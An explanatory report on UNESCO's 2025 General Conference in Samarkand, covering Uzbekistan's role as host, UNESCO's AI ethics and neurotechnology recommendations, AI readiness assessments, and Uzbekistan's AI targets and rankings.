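# UNESCO's 2025 General Conference in Samarkand: AI ethics, Uzbekistan's aims and the outcomes

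## What is UNESCO's General Conference, and why did it meet in Samarkand?

UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a UN agency based in Paris with 194 member states. Many people know it for the World Heritage List. It also runs programmes in education, the sciences and communication, and its member states agree international standards in those fields. In November 2021 they adopted one such standard, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the AI Ethics Recommendation).

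All of UNESCO's member states meet every two years in the General Conference, the organisation's highest decision-making body. Its 43rd session, held in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 30 October to 13 November 2025, was the first outside Paris in forty years. The member states adopted a new standard on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure, analyse or influence the brain and nervous system. Uzbekistan used the session to present a prize for research on AI ethics and to propose its own AI projects.

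### How the General Conference works

The General Conference sets UNESCO's policies, programme and budget. Each member state has one vote, regardless of its size or financial contribution (International Association of Universities, *UNESCO General Conference*). Associate members, non-member states and non-governmental organisations can attend but do not vote.

*The 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand and the 80th Anniversary of the UNESCO Constitution* (2025), by Japan's ambassador to UNESCO, Takehiro Kano (加納), describes how the conference works. Government representatives give national policy speeches in the plenary, the meeting of all delegations. Meanwhile, separate commissions for education, science, culture, and communication and information go through the draft budget and the agenda items in their fields. The commissions then send their texts back to the plenary, which takes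 the formal decision.

The Executive Board, a smaller body of 58 member states, does much of the preparation. According to Kano, it meets twice a year, checks the work of UNESCO's staff (the Secretariat) and makes decisions on the General Conference's behalf between sessions. Six regional groups share the seats. Members serve four years, and the General Conference elects about half of them at each session.

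The Board also decides the provisional agenda. A 2009 UNESCO paper contains the draft decision for the 35th session, which lists the agenda items and lets member states add their own up to 100 days ahead. The Board reviews the timetable too. Before the 40th session, its members examined the Director-General's plan at two successive meetings, according to the background note to UNESCO's *Organization of the Work of the Session* (2019). The Board nominates the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, and the General Conference makes the appointment. In Samarkand, the Conference appointed Khaled El-Enany of Egypt to succeed Audrey Azoulay.

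The General Conference's decisions differ a good deal in legal weight. A convention is a treaty. Under UNESCO's Constitution, the Conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt one, and it binds only the states that join it. Uzbekistan had joined ten conventions by 2025 and was working towards ratifying another, on higher education qualifications, according to an Uzbek government text, *Hosting of the UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand* (2025).

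A recommendation needs only a simple majority to pass, and states do not ratify it. It gives all member states non-binding guidance for national law and policy. Governments must submit it to their competent authorities within a year of the session, but those authorities decide what to do with it. The 2021 AI Ethics Recommendation and the 2025 neurotechnology text are both recommendations.

A side event is a meeting held alongside the official session. It has even less standing, and it takes no decisions for UNESCO. In Samarkand, Kano joined a panel on freedom of expression organised by the Secretariat. Kano also found delegations from Tanzania, Paraguay, Malaysia and elsewhere giving receptions, some to campaign for seats on UNESCO bodies and others to advertise their contributions. The ceremony for Uzbekistan's AI ethics prize was more official than these events because UNESCO took part,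 but it didn't decide anything for the member states either.

News reports about the speech by Uzbekistan's president, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, can mislead. Qalampir.uz's *What was proposed at UNESCO* opens with the claim that an "Artificial Intelligence – School" project "will be launched in Uzbekistan". In the speech, which the same article prints, Mirziyoyev said only that his country was ready to carry out such a project with UNESCO.

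### Uzbekistan's invitation and the decision of 2023

The session met in Samarkand because the Uzbek government offered to host it and the other members agreed. In its vote of thanks, the General Conference cited "the invitation of the Government of the Republic of Uzbekistan" as the basis of the meeting. The Government of Uzbekistan's *UNESCO General Conference Concludes Its Work* (2025) includes the full text.

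The General Conference accepted that offer at its 42nd session, held in Paris from 7 to 22 November 2023. Kun.uz's *Samarkand to host UNESCO General Assembly session in 2025* (2023), published the next day, attributed the news to the Uzbek president's spokesman and quoted the chair of the 42nd session, Simona-Mirela Miculescu, who called the decision "a diplomatic success". The Uzbek government's text on hosting the session says that all 194 member states supported the decision, but it gives no record of a vote, so this may mean only that nobody in the room objected.

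Uzbekistan had been a UNESCO member since 1993 and had already hosted a UNESCO world conference on early childhood education in Tashkent in November 2022, with representatives of nearly 150 countries. Alison Smedley (2025), writing for the UK National Commission for UNESCO, attributed the choice of Samarkand to its cultural heritage and its growing role as a meeting place.

Preparations took almost two years. On 15 March 2024 Mirziyoyev signed a decree that put Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov in charge of an organising committee and made a state enterprise, InterForum, the main operator. According to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan getting prepared to host 43rd session of UNESCO General Conference* (2024), the decree also added two diplomats and a vehicle to Uzbekistan's delegation at UNESCO and ordered postage stamps, gold and silver coins and a picture book in four languages.

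UNESCO's Executive Board discussed preparations for the conference at its 219th session on 26–27 March 2024, according to Uzbekistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The delegation of Uzbekistan took part in the session of the UNESCO Executive Board* (2024). On 17 April 2025, at the 221st session, Uzbek officials gave the Board a progress report. They had briefed member states on visas, transport, hotels and delegation offices in the days before the report, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan presents report on preparations for the 43rd Session of the UNESCO General Conference* (2025).

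Between those two Board sessions, UNESCO's Deputy Director-General, Xing Qu, and the head of Uzbekistan's National Commission for UNESCO, Gayane Umerova, signed a host country agreement in Paris. The state news agency UzA reported the signing on 2 April 2025, in *Samarkand to host the 43rd session of the UNESCO General Conference*. The agreement covered legal, technical and logistical arrangements, according to UNESCO's announcement.

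There is no public figure for what the session cost, or for how Uzbekistan and UNESCO divided the bill. Neither UNESCO's announcement nor Kun.uz's summary of the decree mentions money. The Uzbek organisers were responsible for hotel facilities, local transport, the cultural programme and equipping the venues, so the Uzbek state presumably paid a good part of the expense. A Secretariat report on the organisation of the session reached a preparatory group of the Executive Board in March 2026. Xodjiyev's *UNESCO Headquarters Recognizes 43rd Session in Samarkand as Successful* (2026), an account by the Uzbek state agency Dunyo, repeats the report's praise for the halls and the interpreting but gives no sum.

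### Earlier sessions outside Paris

Mirziyoyev told the opening ceremony that the Samarkand session was the first away from UNESCO's headquarters in 40 years, according to the official text of his address (2025). Some coverage wrongly presented it as the first ever held outside Paris. buzb.uz's *UNESCO National Commissions Convene in Samarkand for the 12th Meeting* says this outright. An Uzbek embassy page, *Samarkand UNESCO Summit*, says the General Conference left Paris for the first time in the organisation's "40 years of existence", although UNESCO is about 80 years old. Both seem to be garbled versions of the correct 40-year claim.

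Samarkand was in fact the ninth. UzA lists the eight before it in *Samarkand to host UNESCO General Conference*:

| Year | City | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Mexico City | 2nd |
| 1948 | Beirut | 3rd |
| 1950 | Florence | 5th |
| 1954 | Montevideo | 8th |
| 1956 | New Delhi | 9th |
| 1976 | Nairobi | 19th |
| 1980 | Belgrade | 21st |
| 1985 | Sofia | 23rd |

Five of the eight earlier sessions held outside Paris took place in UNESCO's first ten years or so. Samarkand appears to be the first host city in Central Asia.

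Holding the conference outside Paris was contentious from the start. Delegates in Mexico City chose Beirut over Paris for the following year by 20 votes to 10, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Venue in Lebanon* (1947). The Director-General had warned that a session in Beirut would take up a tenth of the staff's time and energy, and New Zealand had opposed even the Mexican session because of the expense. After the vote, a Canadian delegate who had opposed Beirut proposed accepting the Lebanese invitation unanimously, and the delegates did so.

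### The venue, the opening and the number of participants

The delegates met at the Silk Road Samarkand complex, a conference and hotel district east of the old town, and held the official sessions in its Congress Center and Expo Center. The complex could not house everybody, so the organisers reserved 1,176 rooms in its eight hotels and another 4,178 in 130 hotels around the city, according to UzA's *More than five thousand guests to attend the 43rd session*. The programme also included a youth forum and a meeting of UNESCO's national commissions, which link each country to the organisation. Guests travelled to Tashkent, Bukhara, Khiva and Shahrisabz for excursions and receptions.

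Khondker Talha, the president of the session, chaired the opening ceremony on 30 October, where Mirziyoyev and Azoulay spoke. The presidents of Serbia and Slovakia, Aleksandar Vučić and Peter Pellegrini, came as guests of honour. More than 150 events, from workshops to concerts, ran alongside the plenary over the next two weeks, according to UzA reporter Khasanov's *The historic UNESCO Samarkand Forum demonstrated Uzbekistan's readiness for active international diplomacy* (2025). Kano was struck by the host's enthusiasm, which extended to a weekend marathon, and by the many Uzbek students who volunteered to look after the delegations.

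A little over 4,600 people attended, according to the Uzbek foreign ministry's closing statement, which appears in Society.uz's *The 43rd session of the UNESCO General Conference officially concluded in Samarkand*. This is the best attendance figure and the only one with a breakdown. The participants included 2,340 delegates, 94 ministers and three heads of state, and represented 184 countries, three associate members and 20 non-governmental and partner organisations. If all 184 countries are UNESCO members, ten of its 194 member states may have stayed away.

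At the opening, Azoulay gave a slightly lower figure of more than 4,500 accredited participants from 181 countries, a record, according to Qalampir.uz. The two figures are compatible because people could still register after the session had begun. The press form on UNESCO's *43 GC Registration* (2025) page, for example, stayed open until 13 November. Journalists' registrations also help explain why the total is so much larger than the number of delegates.

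The outlier, 2,800, comes from *UNESCO's 43rd General Conference in Samarkand*, a text Dunyo published before the opening ceremony. It forecast "more than 2,800 participants from 190 member states and international organizations". The Tashkent Times repeated the number on opening day but described the 190 as countries. Dunyo does not explain whom it was counting. Given the later figure of 2,340 delegates, a plausible guess is that it counted official representatives but not the press and other visitors. UzA had forecast more than 5,000 guests.

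All these numbers come from the organisers. Khasanov reports 4,600 as a record "for the number of delegates", but the foreign ministry's breakdown does not support that. If there was a record, it was for all badge holders, including those who were not delegates.

### UNESCO at eighty, and the departure of the United States

The Samarkand session ended three days before the 80th anniversary of UNESCO's Constitution, which governments signed in London on 16 November 1945. The organisation was also about to lose one of its largest members.

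On 22 July 2025 the United States told Azoulay that it would leave UNESCO. The State Department objected to what it called a "globalist, ideological agenda for international development", as quoted by TASS in *US withdrawal from UNESCO to take effect on December 31, 2026*. It also accused the organisation of bias against Israel, as Axios reported in *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The United States remained a full member until the end of 2026, including during the Samarkand session.

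This is the third American withdrawal (Brookings, *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*, 2025) and the second under President Donald Trump. The United States first left at the end of 1984, complaining of mismanagement, and returned in 2003. It left again at the end of 2018 and came back in 2023.

Azoulay said she deeply regretted the US decision to withdraw but had anticipated it, and by then the American share of UNESCO's budget was down to 8 per cent, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025). *Here We Go Again*, an analysis from the University of California's IGCC, describes UNESCO as openly protecting itself against "America risk" and puts its whole budget at about $1.4 billion.

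In Samarkand, Azoulay made the case for her eight years in office. She said UNESCO's resources had grown by $800 million, or 82 per cent, mainly because voluntary contributions had tripled. This is a departing leader's own account, and donors can stop making voluntary contributions. At the Executive Board in October 2025, member states discussed budget constraints and the effect of withdrawals with "a shared sense of urgency", according to Digital Watch's summary, *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025). Kano, writing two weeks after the session, named the loss of American money among the main tests for the new Director-General.

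As of early December 2026, the withdrawal appears on course for 31 December. No reversal has been reported, and the administration has continued to leave other international bodies. In September it pulled out of a European anti-corruption watchdog, as ABC News reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

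## What does UNESCO ask of states on AI ethics, and how was Uzbekistan assessed?

UNESCO measures national AI policies against its 2021 AI Ethics Recommendation. The full text, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has 141 numbered paragraphs. Most of them address governments, but some also give guidance to companies, researchers and users. They apply to the whole life of an AI system, from research and design to dismantling. UNESCO left out a fixed definition of AI because it expected changes in the technology to make one outdated.

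### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation rests on four values: human rights and human dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Few governments would object to any of these. The ten principles are more practical:

| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires, and assess the risks |
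| Safety and security | Prevent accidental harm and protect systems against attack |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Avoid biased results, offer a remedy for them, and share AI's benefits widely |
| Sustainability | Keep assessing AI's social, economic and environmental effects |
| Privacy and data protection | Handle personal data lawfully and assess the risks to privacy |
| Human oversight and determination | Keep a person or legal entity responsible, and leave life-and-death decisions to humans |
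| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when an algorithm informs a decision about them, and give reasons |
| Responsibility and accountability | Make audits possible and protect whistle-blowers |
| Awareness and literacy | Teach the public about AI and data |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Involve companies, researchers, civil society and marginalised groups |

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence acknowledges that its principles can conflict. For instance, publishing how a system works may expose personal data or help an attacker. Governments have to weigh such conflicts case by case, and any limit they put on human rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

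The Recommendation turns its principles into tasks for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. For example, governments should let people see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with certain exceptions, and should have an independent body oversee this. They should make sure that users can tell whether they are dealing with a machine and can ask for a human instead. They should not give AI systems legal personality. They should also develop AI ethics lessons for every level of education and help workers whose jobs are at risk to retrain. The Recommendation has only one sentence on brain-computer interfaces, a form of neurotechnology, but member states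 adopted a separate recommendation on neurotechnology in Samarkand.

### Social scoring, mass surveillance and the lack of penalties

The bluntest provision, at the end of paragraph 26, is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. Mass surveillance usually means watching a population at large instead of particular suspects. The Recommendation defines neither term, so a government could run a large network of face-recognition cameras and maintain that this was ordinary policing. "Should not" is also softer than the wording elsewhere in the paragraph, which says the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights", but the difference is mostly one of tone because the text is non-binding.

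A country that ignores the Recommendation faces no penalty, and the text sets up no court, complaints procedure or inspectorate. Governments should monitor their own AI policies "credibly and transparently", in keeping with their own conditions and constitutions, and "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an AI observatory to do this. UNESCO's Constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, but a government that reports late, or reports only successes, risks little more than embarrassment.

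Paragraph 141 of the Recommendation leaves states' existing legal obligations unchanged, so a surveillance programme that breaches a human rights treaty is still unlawful.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO can't enforce the Recommendation, so it relies on persuasion and advice. The member states knew that they were starting from different positions, and in paragraph 49 they asked UNESCO to develop a method for interested countries to assess their readiness. UNESCO's staff wrote it with more than 20 outside experts and launched it in Prague in December 2022. The manual, *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), contains more than a hundred questions and indicators.

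A government can request an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices can jointly decide to start one. UNESCO then seeks the backing of senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO's regional staff, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, several ministries, academics, civil society and business. In neighbouring Kazakhstan, which started an assessment in 2026, the team includes five ministries, the Academy of Sciences, the chamber of entrepreneurs, Astana IT University and an NGO called Technowomen, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Implements UNESCO Best International Practices in Artificial Intelligence*.

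A local consultant or research organisation usually coordinates the team and compiles its answers. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event. Halfway through, the members may hold a workshop on gaps in the material, and may go back to the senior officials for data that ministries have been slow to hand over. They present a draft to a wider audience at a closing workshop. UNESCO then publishes the final report, with a roadmap of suggested reforms, on its online AI ethics observatory. The country can repeat the exercise to measure its progress.

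The questions fall into five dimensions, most of which mix statistics with open questions about law and policy. UNESCO can fill in many of the statistics from public databases before the team starts. The example findings below come from UNESCO (2025), a submission to a UN panel on science and technology.

| Dimension | A sample question | A finding from another country |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Can people request information about how public bodies use AI? | Chile: ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality and sharing |
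| Social and cultural | Is there online material for training AI in all official languages? | Senegal: women made up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
| Scientific and educational | How many degree programmes offer a module on AI ethics or a similar subject? | South Africa: 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of about 44% |
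| Economic | What share of job vacancies requires AI skills? | Indonesia: research and development received 0.2% of GDP |
| Technological | How far away is the nearest data centre? | Kenya: internet connectivity was 17% in rural areas and 44% in towns |

In that submission, UNESCO said over 70 countries were carrying out the assessment, but it gave no separate figure for finished reports. More reports have become public since, including Cambodia's, which appeared in the OECD's database of AI policies in May 2026. According to the entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), the country was working on laws about personal data and cybersecurity but had no finalised AI strategy, and its institutions were somewhat fragmented. Much of the money for the assessments comes from the Patrick McGovern Foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission.

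The method depends heavily on the government under assessment, so a government that wanted a flattering report would have many opportunities to influence it. Officials sit on the national team, control access to some of the data and help to shape the roadmap, which has to reflect the country's priorities. They can also update figures that UNESCO has taken from international databases.

UNESCO built in some safeguards. The consultant is supposed to be independent, and under the manual, the team looks for evidence that a law or strategy works as well as whether it exists. Publication lets outsiders check the result, and UNESCO also arranged international peer review at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. These safeguards are weaker in a country where few independent organisations can criticise the government openly, because a seat for civil society on the team may add little.

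Another problem with the idea of "readiness" is that many countries started using AI before anyone assessed them. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) discusses this problem in *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), a study of 26 of its own country assessments.

### The ethical impact assessment

The *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a separate UNESCO tool, is a questionnaire for examining a single AI system. It is mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies, though companies can use it too. If a ministry wants software to sort benefit applications, for example, its officials first describe the system, including whether users can reject or challenge the output. They check that it does not serve social scoring or mass surveillance, and they justify using AI for the job at all. Then they go through the Recommendation's principles, looking for safeguards and possible harm.

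The supplier may have to answer some of the questions, since the buyer often doesn't know how the developers built the product. UNESCO wants officials to start the form before the purchase and return to it regularly once the software is in use. It encourages governments to publish the completed form but can't make them do so. A readiness assessment of the same country would cover the wider rules, such as whether the ministry needs special approval to buy an AI system.

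### Uzbekistan's assessment and its missing report

UNESCO set out to study how ready Uzbekistan was to use AI in education, science and public administration, according to UzA. The project's steering committee met at the Ministry of Digital Technologies in August 2025. The speakers included Bobur Khodjaev, head of the Presidential Administration's department for AI and digitalisation; First Deputy Minister Oleg Pekos; and Sara Noshadi, UNESCO's representative in Uzbekistan.

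The committee heard preliminary findings on all five dimensions, but their content isn't public. *Artificial intelligence readiness assessment in Uzbekistan* (2025), an account by IT Park, the country's technology park, lists the dimensions but gives no results. UzDaily's *Ministry of Digital Technologies and UNESCO Present Preliminary Results* (2025) gives none either. Both mention plans to involve more participants, which suggests the consultation was still too narrow at that stage.

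Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher from Montreal and UNESCO's international expert on the project, presented the results at a side event during the General Conference in Samarkand. The most detailed press account is *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed*, by Abdulaziz Yuldoshev, a reporter for the state newspaper Xalq so'zi. Yuldoshev promises the main conclusions of the research, but the closest he comes to giving one is that Uzbekistan "continues to implement systematic reforms". Most of the rest is a list of targets from a presidential decree.

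UNESCO does not appear to have published the Uzbek report by early December 2026, more than a year after the presentation, so there are no public findings or recommendations for any of the five dimensions. The delay may have an ordinary cause, as the steering committee was already discussing changes to the timetable in August 2025. Until the report is published, nobody outside the project can check what Dilhac and the national experts concluded.

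Other studies give some idea of what a candid report might contain. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Uzbekistan* (2025), from the Center for Policy Research and Outreach at Westminster International University in Tashkent, points to a shortage of skills, gaps in infrastructure, and legal and ethical concerns such as data governance. UNDP's *Adoption of AI in the Private Sector in Uzbekistan* (2026), part of a joint project with the Ministry of Economy and Finance, covers skills problems and the financial, technical and regulatory obstacles that companies face, especially small ones. Both studies overlap with the legal, educational, economic and technological dimensions of UNESCO's assessment, but they cannot replace its results.

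### The government's targets

The figures in Yuldoshev's article are the Uzbek government's targets, so they don't show how ready the country is. Under the decree, by the end of 2026, ministries and companies are to carry out at least 100 AI projects and universities are to open 15 AI laboratories. The government also wants to attract over $1 billion in foreign investment in AI infrastructure by 2030. Schools and universities were due to start teaching AI subjects in the 2026–27 academic year.

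An earlier decree from October 2024 approved the national AI strategy to 2030. Its main targets are $1.5 billion a year in AI products and services, AI in 10 per cent of online government services, and a place among the top 50 countries in an index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Aims to Become a Regional Leader in Artificial Intelligence*.

By August 2026 the government could show progress on some of this. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) mentions more than 20 AI laboratories but doesn't specify how many are at universities. Officials were still stressing the need to bring the number of AI projects above 100 that year. Uzbekistan had $24 million of modern computing equipment in operation and, since July, a supercomputer that ranked 321st in the world. Officials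 proposed spending another $70 million to expand it. The president's office gave no running total for foreign investment.

### The Oxford Insights ranking

UNESCO stresses in its manual that readiness assessments are not meant to rank countries against each other. Oxford Insights does rank countries in its Government AI Readiness Index, where Uzbekistan came 87th in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025).

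Much of this rise seems to reflect planning documents. The 2024 index combined 40 indicators. Uzbekistan scored 100 out of 100 for "Vision", against a world average of 42.55, but only 33.5 for its technology sector, UzDaily reported. The government approved its strategy that year, and the index highlighted Uzbekistan as one of several lower-middle-income countries that had just formalised their plans, according to the Tashkent Times.

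The 2025 results follow a similar pattern. Uzbekistan scored 80.5 for policy and strategy, 45.87 for AI infrastructure, 38.72 for the development and spread of technology, and 54.69 overall, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index*. The categories differ from those of 2024, so some of the eight-place gain may come from the change in method.

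Oxford Insights also advises the government it ranks. Since 2024 the two have worked together on strategic documents about AI in the public sector, ethical frameworks and procurement, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026). In April 2026 they discussed a permanent presence for the company in Uzbekistan. Oxford Insights has helped produce the kind of document that earns points in its own index, and the government has made a high place in that index a national target. There is no sign that the company adjusted any scores.

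Uzbekistan does much worse in other rankings. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index placed it 123rd out of 174 countries and last in Central Asia, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (2024). Oxford Insights ranked it first in Central Asia that same year. Microsoft's 2025 ranking by the share of people who use AI put Uzbekistan 141st out of 147 economies, with about 6.3 per cent, as the Tashkent Times reported.

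## What did the session discuss and decide?

The member states' main decision on technology in Samarkand was to adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. They adopted no new standard on AI, which came up mostly in speeches and side events. They also appointed a Director-General, approved a budget and passed four resolutions on Palestine.

### What the neurotechnology recommendation covers

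Doctors already use neurotechnology. Implants that stimulate the brain relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and brain-computer interfaces let some paralysed people control a computer or an artificial limb. Lennon reports in *Mind over machine*, a UN News article, that a young man in Portugal who could not move any part of his body answered questions from the audience at a 2024 UN conference in Geneva, using an interface that turned his thoughts into speech in his own voice.

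Medical devices like these face strict regulation. Headbands and earbuds that track sleep or stress mostly do not, and their makers are free to sell the data. The market is growing fast. Investment in neurotechnology companies rose by 700 per cent between 2014 and 2021, according to UNESCO's press release from Samarkand, *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025).

The recommendation applies to medical and consumer products, and also to some data that do not come from neurotechnology. Eye movements, changes in heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin can help a company guess a person's emotions. Governments should protect such data too, according to *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a January 2026 brochure by the British, Canadian and German national commissions for UNESCO. A smartwatch is not a neurotechnology, but its heart-rate data fall under the recommendation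 once somebody uses them to infer the wearer's emotions.

### How UNESCO drafted it

Azoulay launched the process in 2019, and consultations began in 2021, according to UNESCO's press release. The General Conference asked for a formal recommendation at its previous session, in November 2023. A group of international experts led by the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany then wrote the text.

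| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The expert group meets for the first time |
| June–July 2024 | UNESCO consults the public and governments on a first draft |
| August 2024 | The experts revise the draft |
| September–December 2024 | Governments send written comments |
| April 2025 | Governments receive a second draft |
| 12–16 May 2025 | Government experts negotiate the text in Paris |

The dates come from a July 2025 briefing by Japan's education ministry (MEXT) and slides by UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz, which Inserm (2026), the French medical research institute, put online. Feinholz counted 160 experts from 80 countries at the May meeting, but according to the Japanese briefing there were about 200 participants from 80 countries. The larger figure may include observers. UNESCO says the drafters drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society.

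### When did the member states adopt it?

Sources give 5, 11 or 12 November as the date of adoption. The best-supported date is 11 November.

The commission for social and human sciences began a two-day meeting on 5 November, according to the timetable in MEXT's report on the session, *第43回ユネスコ総会（結果報告）* (2026). UNESCO's press release came out the same day. Its headline said that UNESCO "adopts" the standard, but its first sentence said only that member states had taken "the final step towards adopting" it. Lennon's article said delegates had "formally adopted" the text on Wednesday. Global Issues' repost of the article, *Mind over machine* (2025), is dated 5 November, so that Wednesday was the first day of the commission's meeting.

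The decision on 5 November was therefore almost certainly approval in commission, and the plenary still had to vote. MEXT confirms that the plenary formally adopted the text but gives no date. The three national commissions date the adoption to 11 November, as does *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a paper on regulation whose reference list links to UNESCO's legal page on the recommendation. The recommendation took effect on 12 November, which probably explains why Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives that as the day of adoption. UNESCO (2025) had told journalists on 31 October to expect the vote on 12 or 13 November, so the plenary seems to have voted slightly early.

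Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) also says that more than 190 countries adopted the text, but the host counted 184 countries in Samarkand.

### Consent, mental privacy, workers and children

Under the recommendation, people should be free to decide whether to use neurotechnology and to stop using it. Governments should require explicit consent or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares neural data or other data that reveal mental states. They can make an exception for life-threatening medical emergencies.

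As the national commissions describe the clause, the alternative of "a legal basis" would let a state pass a law that permits collection without consent and still comply. Under paragraph 75, which narrows this gap, governments should make sure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control, to force people into political conformity, or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". A government could make such surveillance lawful at home, but it would still have to argue that it wasn't arbitrary.

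The rules for employers are more detailed. If a haulage company wants its drivers to wear headbands that detect fatigue, it should first consult the drivers and their representatives and decide jointly with them. Each driver should then opt in individually and have the right to leave at any time. The company should not collect data outside working hours, or share any data with outsiders without the driver's explicit approval and a legal basis. The rules are weakest against pressure from the employer or colleagues, since a driver who refuses may worry about losing shifts. The recommendation rules out both explicit and implicit coercion, but labour inspectors would find implicit coercion hard to prove.

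The recommendation is slightly less strict about children's use of neurotechnology than UNESCO's press release suggests. The release says it advises against non-therapeutic use, but according to the national commissions, governments may allow other uses that have scientific support and serve the child's interests, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties or giving disabled children better access to sport. Healthy children should not use neurotechnology simply to perform better. Schools that use it need oversight, partly because pupils may come to depend on the devices or lose skills.

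Some of the most specific proposals concern advertising. Governments should ban marketing to people while they sleep and ban recommender systems from using neural data to manipulate users, according to Inside Privacy. They should restrict the use of neural data for "nudging", or steering people's choices without forbidding any. Extended-reality glasses and earbuds with neural sensors should have a simple way to opt out. No one should pressure adults to use neurotechnology to enhance their abilities.

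These points are advice, as in every UNESCO recommendation, although the national commissions summarise many of them in legal-sounding words such as "shall" and "prohibits". Inside Privacy suggests they could become a starting point for binding legislation, or help regulators argue cases under existing privacy laws. It notes that the EU's AI Act drew in part on UNESCO's 2021 AI Ethics Recommendation.

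UNESCO calls the neurotechnology text the first global standard in its field. That claim depends on the word "global", because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already had its own recommendation on neurotechnology. Legal protection remains patchy. Signals from a gaming headset could one day serve as evidence against the wearer in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). In October 2026 the UN human rights official Claudia Fuentes Julio presented a report to the General Assembly on neurotechnology in justice systems. The report calls for a ban on coercive and abusive uses, much the same principle that UNESCO's members had agreed on a year earlier.

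### The link to UNESCO's work on AI

UNESCO's neurotechnology text follows the pattern of its AI Ethics Recommendation. It moves from values to principles and then to tasks for governments, and covers a product's whole life cycle. UNESCO also plans readiness and ethical impact assessments for neurotechnology, as it has for AI, according to Inside Privacy.

The subjects also overlap in practice. Companies increasingly use AI to turn electrical signals or pulse readings from sensors into claims about a person's attention or mood. Feinholz told Lennon that AI already profiles people, but that measuring brain activity directly adds the possibility of reading, and even altering, their mental states. She wanted a chain of accountability like the one in a restaurant, where a customer who falls ill after eating spaghetti carbonara can complain without knowing how to cook it.

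That argument works best when a device does something obviously wrong, as when a diner gets a stomach ache. Someone may never find out that the maker of their headband sold an inference about their anxiety to an advertiser, so the rules on consent and transparency matter more here than the right to complain.

### No new standard on AI

The 2021 AI Ethics Recommendation remained UNESCO's main AI standard after Samarkand. MEXT's report lists the main agenda items as the programme and budget, the neurotechnology recommendation, the appointment of the Director-General and a plan to revise two older recommendations on the status of teachers by 2027. None of these is an AI standard. The *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Delegation to UNESCO, doesn't mention a new AI standard either. Japan and Germany both took an active part in the neurotechnology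 negotiations, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a new global text on AI.

It is less clear whether the session considered a report on how states apply the existing one. Neither the Japanese nor the German summary mentions such a report. The General Conference may have taken note of one without much debate, as often happens with such documents, but there is no sign that the session set new obligations for governments on AI.

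### AI in museums, misinformation and India's statement

AI was more prominent outside the formal decisions. On 1 November, two events in Samarkand were titled "The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Museums". UNESCO held an official side event from 9.30 am to 12.30 pm, and an international conference followed from 2 pm to 4.30 pm. The Uzbekistan Art and Culture Development Foundation, a state body, organised and paid for the conference, according to UNESCO's registration page (2025). The foundation's partners were UNESCO, the French culture ministry and the Musée Guimet, the French national museum of Asian art.

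The morning event's starting points included the 2021 AI Ethics Recommendation and UNESCO's 2015 recommendation on museums, according to SCAI's *The role of artificial intelligence in museums* (2025), an announcement by the Sorbonne's AI centre. The afternoon conference brought together museums, international organisations and technology companies to discuss how AI could help preserve cultural heritage, according to the Uzbekistan Art and Culture Development Foundation's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Museums conference opens in Samarkand*. Neither event took decisions for UNESCO, nor did the presentation of Uzbekistan's readiness assessment.

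In a debate on misinformation, the rector of the University of Oslo warned against AI shaped only by Western perspectives. This concern fits the AI Ethics Recommendation's emphasis on diversity. Museums have a practical reason to share it, because a system trained mostly on Western catalogues may describe a Central Asian object badly or in another culture's terms.

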